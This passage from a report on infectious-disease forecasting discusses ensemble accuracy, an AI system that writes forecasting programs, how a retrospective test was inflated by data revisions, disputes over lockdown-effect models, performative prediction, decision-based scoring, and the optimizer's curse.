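Forecasts of other respiratory diseases show a similar pattern. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) examined ten seasons of US influenza forecasts and found that no type of model was consistently best, but ensembles did better overall. In Europe, an ensemble for flu-like illness beat individual models in most countries but was overconfident and performed worse in some weeks, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

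A single model can beat the ensemble over a whole season. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists an average WIS of 128.6 for the best model of the 2024–25 influenza season, against 140.8 for the ensemble. But about 30 teams took part, and with that many, one may well beat the ensemble in a given year. Its win is therefore weaker evidence about the next season than the 9% margin suggests.

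### Pooling projections months ahead

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tested pooling over much longer periods. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of scenario projections and published all but two, a practice round and one that Omicron invalidated before its release. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the next 12 to 52 weeks. Thirteen teams took part in all, and most used compartmental models.

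Nearly every round had four scenarios, built from two uncertain factors with an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each. If the factors were vaccine uptake and the spread of a variant, for example, one scenario would combine high uptake with slow spread. The organizers wanted the true value of each factor to fall between the two assumed values. Data existed to check this for 19 of the 28 factors, and it was true for 14 of them.

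Many of the failures came from developments outside the chosen factors. In 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant (Delta in the second to fifth rounds). This happened an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16 weeks. Some of that time had passed before officials could use the results, because defining the scenarios and publishing the projections took about five weeks.

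To keep failed assumptions from counting as model error, Howerton and colleagues dropped all weeks after an unanticipated variant caused more than half of US infections. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions had come closest to events, or two scenarios when the data did not show which was closer. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations.

In those weeks, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 79% of case outcomes, compared with a median of 40% for individual models. Results were similar for hospital admissions (80% against 42%) and deaths (78% against 42%). Pooling roughly doubled coverage, but about one outcome in five still fell outside the intervals. These figures also exclude the weeks when the assumptions had failed, and a planner using the projections at the time could not have known when those weeks would begin.

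The ensemble was a trimmed linear opinion pool. For each possible count, it discarded the highest and lowest of the models' probabilities and averaged the rest. In 42 comparisons, covering three outcomes in each of 14 rounds, the ensemble came first 19 times, more often than any single model, and in the top three 39 times. It also beat the untrimmed pool and the median version of the Vincent average, which suggests that it helped to preserve these models' disagreements, apart from the extremes. The Forecast Hub's ensemble was rarely the best on a single forecast, but these comparisons average over many forecasts, which favours a method that avoids large errors.

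The ensemble had 46% less error for cases, 39% less for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths than a naive model that assumed no change for the whole period. Results varied greatly between rounds, and in the worst round the ensemble's error for cases was more than three times the naive model's.

The scenario projections were less accurate than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble, with about 1.5 times the error for cases, 1.4 times for hospital admissions and twice for deaths. Most of the four-week forecasts had the advantage of using data that did not exist when the teams made their projections. However, Howerton and colleagues used hindsight to pick the most realistic scenarios, which favoured the projections.

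Projections were weakest at predicting increases. Howerton and colleagues classified each week as increasing, flat or decreasing compared with two weeks earlier. The ensemble's median classified 43% of weeks correctly, against 33% for random guessing, but it identified only 24% of the increases. It projected a decrease for another 23% of the increases and a flat trend for the rest. Using the top of the projected range instead of the median identified 46% of increases but also produced more false alarms.

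Three episodes show what the ensemble could and couldn't correct:

- Before the Delta wave in summer 2021, two rounds bracketed how transmissible the variant was, but the ensemble still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier viruses in other ways, and that people relaxed during a lull in early summer. Specifying one property of the variant correctly did not remove the errors the teams shared about everything else.
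- For the first Omicron wave, the ensemble followed the course of the epidemic well for three months. Early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios. So many people were susceptible to the new variant, and behaviour was so stable, that several of the usual uncertainties mattered less.
- In the round that followed, the models disagreed widely and the ensemble did badly. Some models reacted strongly to small differences in how immunity was assumed to fade over time, even with the same average duration of protection. The scenarios' assumptions about waning agreed with later research, so disagreement between models did not guarantee that their errors would cancel.

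An accurate projection did not always mean that the model was right. If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios nearest to reality should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 comparisons. In some of the others, Howerton and colleagues write, the ensemble was right for the wrong reasons.

### Forecasting models written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, September 2025) took a different approach to beating the ensemble. It presented Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a system from Google researchers in which a large language model writes and rewrites forecasting programs. ERA scores each new program on past data, then chooses which program to rewrite next, balancing programs with the best scores against those it has seldom tried. It keeps every earlier version, so it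 can return to one when a line of changes stops helping. Each COVID-19 search produced about 2,000 programs, scored by WIS.

The paper contains two comparisons with the official COVID-19 ensemble for US hospital admissions. The more widely quoted one covers only three weekly forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. The researchers had ERA reproduce eight existing models from short descriptions and combine pairs of them into hybrids. They also used two other AI tools to propose new ideas. ERA developed the programs using six earlier weeks, from late February to late March. On the three April dates, 14 strategies beat the ensemble: ten hybrids, three based on the AI-proposed ideas and one reproduction. Nine of the generated models did worse than the baseline.

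The other comparison covered the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA built and selected a model using the previous six weeks of data, then forecast the following weeks. Its average WIS was 26, which was 11% better than the ensemble's 29.

The best of 2,000 programs in a search will have been partly lucky in the weeks used to choose it, so its score for those weeks makes it look better than it is. Both comparisons removed that advantage by testing on later weeks. In the April test, however, the 14 winners were identified by their results in the test weeks, so their scores again partly reflect luck.

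Suppose 28 hybrids were all as accurate as the ensemble in the long run, but chance shifted each one's three-week score by about 5% in either direction. About 14 of them would beat the ensemble, and the best would look about 10% better. The real hybrids also shared components, and two simple models, one based on historical averages and one on recent trends, appeared most often in the winning hybrids. If conditions in April happened to suit those two models, many hybrids would have beaten the ensemble for the same reason, so the 14 wins are not independent evidence. The April test shows that ERA can produce competitive models, but three weeks are too few to measure how much better they are.

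The season-long comparison avoided this problem because it scored one selected model for each period, but it had another flaw. ERA used the hospital data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the teams behind the official ensemble had forecast each week from the figures available at the time, many of which hospitals later corrected. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored this difference.

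In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured how much the leakage mattered by sorting the forecasts according to how much officials later revised the most recent count.

| Later revision of the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
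| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the data had barely changed, and ERA's advantage was greatest where the original figures had been most misleading. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leaked information explains almost all of the gain, although they call it impressive that an automated system matched the official ensemble.

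Live forecasting rules out this kind of leak, because nobody has the corrected data yet. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Google Research (2026) reports that by April 2026 its forecasts were at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases, ahead of the CDC's ensembles.

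These results are much stronger evidence than the April test. Google had to submit each forecast before the outcome was known, so it could not choose the best ones afterwards. Finishing first on three leaderboards is also harder to put down to luck than finishing first on one, which some team has to do. Bracher and Funk find the live performance convincing but note that the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly over time.

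The winning system also differed from the one in the original paper. Google had changed it to combine several generated models into an ensemble instead of selecting a single model for each period.

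## Why an accurate forecast can still support a bad decision

A model can rank first for forecast accuracy and still be little help to a planner. Evaluators score forecasts by how close they came to what happened, but a planner needs to know what would happen under a measure that nobody has taken yet, in a population that may read the forecast and react to it. Planners also usually care more about some errors than others.

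### Two explanations for the same deaths

European governments introduced their first COVID-19 measures in quick succession in March 2020. In *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) described a model for estimating how much each measure had slowed the virus. The team, mostly at Imperial College London, worked backwards from the number of deaths in 11 countries.

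The model's central quantity is R, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. New infections equal R times recent infections, weighted by how likely people are to pass on the virus after each number of days. A share of those infections lead to deaths some weeks later. R starts at R₀ and can change only when a government introduces a measure:

R = R₀ × exp(−sum of the effects of the measures in force)

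An effect of 1.66, for example, multiplies R by about 0.19, a reduction of 81%. The version of the paper published in *Nature* estimated this reduction for lockdown, with an interval of 75% to 87%. The paper also estimated that the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths, and Imperial College London repeated that figure in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. According to *The coronavirus response*, an article about the influence of such models, the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

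The model allows R to fall only when a government measure begins, so it counts any reduction from people choosing to stay at home as an effect of a measure. The 3.1 million figure also depends on a comparison with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour, however many people die.

Researchers in Sweden reran the published code and looked closely at Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model gave the last measure introduced in each country an extra, country-specific effect. In Sweden, that measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that such bans had cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

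The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last. This was easy to justify, since Sweden had closed some schools but not others and had banned gatherings of over 500 people before banning those of over 50. Each time, the model attributed most of the slowdown to whichever measure was now last. The critics agreed that the measures had slowed the virus together, but thought nobody could tell from the deaths how much each had contributed.

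Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, went further. Three of the four authors had also written the article arguing that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. They applied a second Imperial model, built for the United States, to the European data. In this model R follows Google's data on how much people move around, plus a term that can drift from week to week. The two models fitted daily deaths about equally well but gave very different accounts of lockdown:

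| Country | Measures model: R just before lockdown | Measures model: R at lockdown | Mobility model: R at lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| France | 4.06 | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

In the mobility model, R was below 1 and infections were already falling when lockdown began in four of the ten countries that imposed one. Chin and colleagues concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were grossly exaggerated. They also accused the Imperial team of selective reporting, because the team had both models before the *Nature* paper appeared.

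The evidence against lockdown is weaker than the evidence against the 81% figure. The mobility model did better on standard measures of fit, but people may move less because of a lockdown, or because they expect one. The model's estimates were also unstable. Its estimate of R in Belgium at lockdown was 4.83 with data up to early May 2020 but 1.43 with data up to mid-July, and the two 95% intervals do not overlap. In a third model, which included both mobility and measures, the data up to early May were compatible with anything from no benefit from lockdown to an almost complete stop to transmission. With the data up to mid-July, lockdown had a statistically significant effect.

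Discussing a different study in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?*, a 2021 post on Andrew Gelman's website, Flaxman warned that people too often read "lack of evidence for an effect" as "no effect". The warning also applies to the early results of the third model.

The Imperial team addressed the problem in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian Modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues, 2020). They first estimated R day by day without giving the model the start dates of any measures, then tested what best explained the changes in R. Measures explained those changes far better than mobility alone, and lockdown still had the largest effect when the model included both measures and mobility. Chin and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, possibly because the weekly drift term in their mobility model absorbed whatever mobility could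 not explain.

Bhatt and colleagues also estimated that lockdown reduced R by 18% through reduced mobility, much less than its total effect. The precision of this estimate is unclear because their 95% interval of 12% to 44% excludes zero, yet they put the probability of a positive effect at only about 90%. They acknowledge that a proper causal analysis was beyond their scope and that the effects of measures introduced close together are hard to separate.

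Gelman argues in his post that a lockdown has an effect only relative to some alternative. If most people are already staying at home, an order to do so changes little. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* tested three methods on US data and found that those without a comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of government measures, because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily.

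Both Imperial models reproduce the deaths that occurred, but they give different estimates of what would have happened without a lockdown, which is what a planner needs to know. Fitting the same deaths more closely would not show which estimate is right.

### The UK Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that the country should have locked down a week before 23 March 2020. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* states that modelling "shows" there would have been about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The report's executive summary put the reduction at 48%. Together, these figures imply about 48,000 deaths in the modelled first wave and 25,000 with the earlier lockdown. The figure came from a paper by Knock and colleagues and reached the inquiry through evidence from Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London.

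Estimates of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would prevent depend on how fast infections are growing. Suppose a lockdown works equally well whenever it starts, so that later deaths are proportional to the number of people infected on the first day. Starting a week earlier then divides those deaths by the factor by which infections grow that week. If infections grow 2.7-fold in a week, as in the early phase of the SIR example, the earlier start prevents 63% of deaths. If they grow 1.9-fold, it prevents about 48%, and if they grow 1.2-fold, only 17%.

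The size of the benefit depends on how fast infections were growing just before lockdown, and the two Imperial models disagree about this. A separate reconstruction from UK death records suggests that fatal infections were falling before lockdown began. Flaxman and colleagues' model gives the same result when its assumptions about R are relaxed.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected to the Inquiry's presentation after someone raised concerns about the executive summary, which had claimed that modelling "has established" the reduction. In a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator's director general, Humpherson (2026), also warned that readers could misunderstand what the 23,000 referred to. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the estimate took account of voluntary restrictions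 in the week before a mandatory lockdown, which the original paper had not made clear. A lockdown that follows such a week is a different policy from one that comes without warning.

In the reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report said an earlier lockdown "could have" prevented the deaths. He stood by the Inquiry's finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence, not one model.

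Other critics rejected the estimate itself. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of treating speculative modelling as historical fact (GB News, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). An article in UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. These findings are reasons to doubt a very large effect, but an average across countries does not measure how many deaths a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented in England. Countries locked down at different stages of their epidemics, and people had already changed their behaviour to different degrees.

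The Inquiry's advice to act earlier does not require a figure as precise as its headline number. If infections were still growing, an earlier lockdown would have prevented some deaths. But a government weighing those deaths against the harms of lockdown needs to know roughly how many there would be, and estimates of 17% and 63% could lead to different decisions.

### Forecasts that change what happens

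The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships in past data are a poor guide to new policies. The data reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and people adjust when the policy changes.

Suppose a first lockdown halves contacts because people are frightened and expect it to last only a few weeks. A planner then designs a series of six lockdowns, assuming that each will also halve contacts. By the third or fourth, people may be tired of complying, or may see all their friends in the days before the lockdown starts. The original estimate could be correct for the first lockdown and still make the series look much more effective than it would be.

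Publishing a forecast can also change behaviour, even if the government does nothing. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes that occur once people have reacted to it. In symbols, let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when a forecaster publishes model θ, and let the loss measure forecast error. Then θ* is stable if

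θ* minimizes, over all θ, the average loss of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ*)

Every outcome in this formula comes from D(θ*), so the forecaster has no reason to switch models after seeing how people respond to θ*. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such a model as unchanged by retraining.

For example, suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody hears a warning. The more deaths a forecast predicts, the more careful people become, so that a forecast of f deaths leads to

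deaths = 1,000 − 0.6f

A forecaster who predicts 1,000 deaths sees only 400. If the same situation arises again and the forecaster publishes 400, people relax and 760 die. If the forecaster keeps publishing the latest death toll as the next forecast, the forecasts go to 760, 544, 674 and so on, gradually settling at 625. This forecast is stable because publishing it leads to exactly 625 deaths.

If people respond more strongly, so that a forecast of f deaths leads to 1,000 − 1.2f deaths, the stable forecast is about 455, but repeatedly replacing the forecast with the latest result never reaches it. Starting from 500, the forecasts become 400, 520 and 376, swinging further each time. In this example, moving only halfway towards each new result brings the forecast from 500 to 450 and then to 455.

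Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved a more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, without making any assumption about how people respond. It covers any learning method whose average loss over time is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Such methods converge to a stable equilibrium, although this may require choosing at random among several models. The paper also explains why common methods such as gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, tend to prevent runaway feedback.

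A stable forecast is accurate but does not necessarily lead to a good outcome. In the first example, the accurate forecast of 625 deaths leads to 625 deaths, while the inaccurate forecast of 1,000 leads to only 400. A health agency might therefore be tempted to exaggerate, but if it did, people would probably respond less to its next warning.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) distinguishes stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest error after the forecast has influenced the outcome. In the example, 625 is both stable and performatively optimal. When outcomes are uncertain, the stable and optimal forecasts can differ, because a forecaster may be able to reduce error, without necessarily helping anyone, by publishing a forecast that makes people behave more predictably.

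Ordinary scoring is unreliable when people react to a forecast. Suppose a forecast of 1,000 deaths prompts a reaction that prevents 600 of them. The forecast then has an error of 600, while a rival who privately predicted 400 gets a perfect score, even if that prediction depended on the other forecaster's warning. The weighted interval score rewards honest forecasts only if publishing them does not change the outcome, so it cannot distinguish a useful warning from a false alarm. To do that, an evaluator has to estimate how many people would have died without the warning, which means estimating the effect of an intervention.

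### How many beds to prepare

Even when a forecast has no effect on the outcome, planners have to decide which errors they most want to avoid. Suppose a hospital must prepare q beds before it knows how many patients will need one. Each missing bed costs a, and each unused bed costs b. If the hospital adds one more bed, there are two possibilities:

- More than q patients arrive, so the extra bed saves a. The probability of this is 1 − F(q), where F(q) is the probability that at most q patients arrive.
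- At most q patients arrive, so the extra bed stands empty and costs b. The probability of this is F(q).

Adding beds is worthwhile as long as a(1 − F(q)) is greater than bF(q). The hospital should stop when the two are equal, which gives

F(q) = a/(a + b)

The best number of beds is the a/(a + b) quantile of demand, where a is the cost of each missing bed and b is the cost of each unused one. If a missing bed is nine times as costly as an unused one, the hospital should prepare enough beds to meet demand 90% of the time. The median is the right choice only if the two costs are equal.

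Suppose demand for beds follows a bell curve with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. A forecast gives the correct median but a standard deviation of only 10. Its 90% quantile is 113 beds, but the true one is 138.

| Beds prepared | Chance of a shortage | Average beds missing | Average beds unused | Average cost (a = 9, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the median) | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 120 |
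| 113 (the overconfident forecast) | 33% | 6.6 | 19.6 | 79 |
| 138 (the true 90% quantile) | 10% | 1.5 | 39.5 | 53 |

The hospital thinks it has accepted a 10% chance of running short, but the actual chance is one in three. On average, its costs are 50% higher than they need to be. By contrast, a forecast with a median of 120 and a standard deviation of 14 would get both figures wrong but would lead the hospital to prepare the right number of beds. COVID-19 forecasts often had intervals that were too narrow, so hospitals that relied on them risked preparing too few beds.

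The weighted interval score (WIS) penalizes overconfidence, but it is not designed for this hospital. It equals twice the average of the costs above over all of a forecast's quantiles, with a + b = 1 and a different split between a and b for each quantile. A forecast with a good score would serve many different planners well on average. The hospital needs only the 90% quantile, but the 10% quantile counts just as much towards the score.

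### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they support

In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts by how well they support a different decision, how to divide a limited supply among several regions. They used each model's forecasts to find the division expected to leave the least need unmet, then calculated how much need it would actually have left unmet.

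If one region is more likely than another to run short of beds, moving a bed from the second to the first reduces the expected unmet need. The best division therefore gives all regions the same chance of a shortage, so each gets the same quantile of its own forecast.

Suppose region A will need 100 beds and region B will need 50, but only 120 are available. Two models produce forecasts whose uncertainty is proportional to their size, so the planner divides the beds in proportion to the forecasts:

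| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Total error | Beds for A | Beds for B | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 64 | 56 | 36 |

Model 1 predicts twice the actual need in both regions, but it gets the ratio right, so allocating beds based on its forecast leaves as little unmet need as possible. Model 2's forecast is much closer to the actual numbers, but following it sends six unnecessary beds to B while A runs short. The doubling would have mattered a great deal if the hospital in the previous example had used model 1 to decide how many beds to build.

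When Gerding and colleagues applied their score to forecasts of US COVID-19 hospitalizations, it could rank models substantially differently from the WIS. The model with the best WIS was therefore not necessarily the best one for dividing scarce supplies. Their score is specific to that decision, so a model that does well on it may be a poor choice for a different decision.

The same distinction matters for forecasts from large language models. Makkuni and Joshi (2026), in *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, tested forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations one week ahead in 60 Pennsylvania counties. One method gave a language model the previous eight weekly values and asked for the next. A hybrid method had it predict intensive care beds, ventilator use and internet searches about loss of smell, then put those predictions into a conventional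 statistical model. In the third of counties with the most hospitalizations, the results were:

| Method | Average percentage error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 17.9% | +0.6% |
| Exponential smoothing (extends recent trends) | 15.5% | −5.4% |
| Language model alone | 19.6% | −1.7% |
| Statistical model with outside indicators | 26.1% | +4.1% |
| Hybrid | 18.8% | −2.7% |

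The hybrid improved on the statistical model but did not beat repeating the latest value. Exponential smoothing had the smallest error but the largest bias, in the direction that leaves hospitals short of beds. Makkuni and Joshi warn that such a method can be a problem for planners despite its accuracy.

None of the methods could consistently anticipate changes in demand, and most forecasts trailed the actual trend by about a week. This may be partly because each weekly value was a 14-day average, so it shared half its days with the previous value. This overlap makes the latest value a strong forecast of the next one in ordinary weeks, but hospitals most need help when the trend changes direction.

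The study compared methods by error, bias and timing but did not test any decisions about beds or staff. The methods produced single numbers without prediction intervals, so a hospital that wanted to prepare for the 90th percentile of demand could not find it from these forecasts. Makkuni and Joshi ran the language model three times to see how much its answers varied, but three similar answers can all be wrong, so this variation measures only the model's inconsistency.

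## Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a planner estimates how many deaths each of several measures would prevent and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and a measure is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. The chosen measure therefore tends to prevent fewer deaths than the planner expects, even if the estimates are right on average for every measure. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

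Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let μ(i) be the true value of option i and x(i) its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option that is truly best b. Then

x(c) − μ(c) ≥ x(c) − μ(b) ≥ x(b) − μ(b)

The first step holds because b has the highest true value, so subtracting μ(b) leaves no more than subtracting μ(c). The second holds because c has the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so x(b) − μ(b) averages zero over all the errors they might contain, and x(c) − μ(c) must therefore average zero or more. On average, then, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate, and strictly less if there is any chance that another option's estimate will exceed that of the best one. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, equally large or bell-shaped.

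### From three options to a thousand

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of exactly zero. Their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one estimate is above zero seven times out of eight, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The planner expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With more options, the expected disappointment grows:

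| Number of equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An official who considers 40 start dates and 25 lengths for a lockdown has 1,000 schedules to compare. Suppose an epidemic model estimates the deaths that each would prevent, with a standard error of 500. If the schedules were equally good and their errors independent, the winner would appear to prevent about 1,620 more deaths than it really would. With only three schedules, the overestimate would be about 425. To keep it that small with 1,000 schedules, the official would need estimates almost four times as precise. If the errors came only from limited data, this would take about 15 times as much data.

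Equally good options are the worst case. When some options are clearly better, the best one often wins on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler also tried three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. Their original paper understated the disappointment because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
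|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper gave 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

Disappointment is different from regret, which is what *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, calls the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. If all three options are equally good, the planner is disappointed by 0.85 but regret is zero, since no other choice would have been better. With a gap of 1, disappointment is 0.54 and regret is about 0.3, the average amount by which the chosen option is worse than the best one.

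Andrew Gelman's July 2026 post *The optimizer's curse* similarly distinguishes excessive optimism about a decision's value, which he calls the curse, from the decision, which may be sensible. He considers a planner who makes many separate choices and then adds up the expected results. Suppose 50 regions each choose between two equally good measures, and each estimate has a standard error of 100 deaths prevented. Every region overestimates its chosen measure by 56 deaths prevented on average, so the national total is about 2,800 too high. Ordinary errors would partly cancel across the regions, but these do not, because choosing the higher estimate biases every region's figure upward.

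### Shared errors and option-specific errors

Estimates from one epidemic model are rarely independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate what this changes with two equally good options, each of whose estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If that amount is 100 deaths, the results are:

| How the two errors are related | What the planner sees | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
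|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Both high or both low | 0 |
| Independent | At least one high, 75% of the time | 50 |
| Always opposite | One high, every time | 100 |

An error that is the same for every option cannot change which option ranks first. Suppose the model predicts 2,000 too many deaths among people infected before the earliest possible lockdown. Every schedule's predicted death toll is then 2,000 too high, but the schedules stay in the same order. The official would prepare for too many deaths but still choose the right schedule. Arbuzov (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards in *Decision System Engineering*. A judge can influence who wins by favouring particular competitors, but not by raising every score equally.

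If the model ignores the fact that people tire of lockdowns, it will overestimate the benefit of long lockdowns more than that of short ones, and a search over schedules will tend to pick a long one. The search selects for this error because the error is larger for some schedules than for others.

A single wrong parameter can cause errors of this second kind, even though the predictions for every schedule depend on it. If the official's model has the wrong basic reproduction number, R0, its predictions for early and late lockdowns will be wrong by different amounts. Using the same model for every option therefore does not cancel the errors.

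Partly shared errors reduce the curse without removing it. If the errors of any two equally good schedules have correlation ρ, the expected disappointment is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected disappointment in the earlier example falls from 1,620 deaths to about 510. Schedules with neighbouring start dates probably have even more closely correlated errors, so a search over 1,000 schedules may amount to a choice between far fewer distinct options.

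Some of the differences between schedules may be chance variation in the simulation. An official can reduce its effect on the comparison by simulating each schedule more times, or by using the same random numbers for all of them so that the chance errors are more alike. Neither step corrects a wrong assumption about how people behave.

### Giving uncertain estimates less weight

When all the estimates are equally uncertain, choosing the option with the highest estimate is usually still the best a planner can do. But it can be a poor rule when some options are much better studied than others. Arbuzov describes an auction in which ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one bidder knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all bid too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A precisely measured intervention has the same disadvantage against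 nine equally good ones with very uncertain estimates.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner believed beforehand. Suppose that the true values of measures of this kind follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, called the prior. The estimate x equals the true value μ plus a bell-shaped error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible μ, given x, is proportional to

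exp[ −(x − μ)²/(2σ²) − (μ − m)²/(2τ²) ]

The most probable value is where the slope is zero, which requires

(x − μ)/σ² = (μ − m)/τ²

Solving for μ gives the revised estimate:

revised estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is also the average of the possible true values, because the combined curve is a bell curve too. The weight w is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when its error is large compared with the real differences between measures. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean.

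Suppose similar measures have prevented 100 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 150, and the planner can afford only one of two new ones:

| | Well-studied measure | Poorly studied measure |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths prevented | 300 | 500 |
| Standard error (σ) | 50 | 300 |
| Weight on the estimate (w) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Revised estimate | 280 | 180 |

Before the correction, the poorly studied measure appeared to prevent 200 more deaths than the other measure, but after it, the poorly studied measure appears to prevent 100 fewer. Its initial estimate would have to be above 1,000 for it to rank first after the correction. If both standard errors had been the same, shrinkage would have lowered the planner's expectations without changing the ranking.

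### Does a proper Bayesian avoid the curse?

One reply to Smith and Winkler is that the curse affects only people who use raw estimates. The statistician Philip Dawid made a version of this argument in 1994, saying that a Bayesian's conclusions already take all the data into account, so "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young, *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020).

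The argument is correct if the prior and the assumed errors are right. An unbiased estimate is right on average across the estimates that one true value might produce, whereas a revised estimate is right on average across the true values that might lie behind the estimates the planner has seen. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 LessWrong post, quotes Smith and Winkler's explanation of why this matters. Planners know the estimates when they choose, but not the true values. They would choose the same option in every case with the same estimates, and its true value across those cases would average exactly the revised estimate.

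Ben-Haim objects by asking where the probabilities come from. In the example above, the order of the two measures reverses only if τ is below about 290. A planner who thinks measures vary much more, and sets τ at 600, would get revised estimates of 299 and 420 and choose the poorly studied measure. Getting σ right matters just as much. If the planner kept the original τ but believed that the poorly studied measure's standard error was 100 instead of 300, its revised estimate would be 377, again the higher of the two. This mistake is realistic, because COVID-19 forecasters often published intervals that were too narrow.

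A vague prior does not avoid the problem either. A very large τ makes w almost 1, so the planner is again using the raw estimates. Rasines and Young point out that such a prior looks neutral but implies that true effects are probably large, in which case selection would do little harm. Suppose researchers report an effect only when its estimate is above zero, and the standard error is 1. The reported estimates are almost unbiased if the true effect is 3, but they average 0.8 if the true effect is zero.

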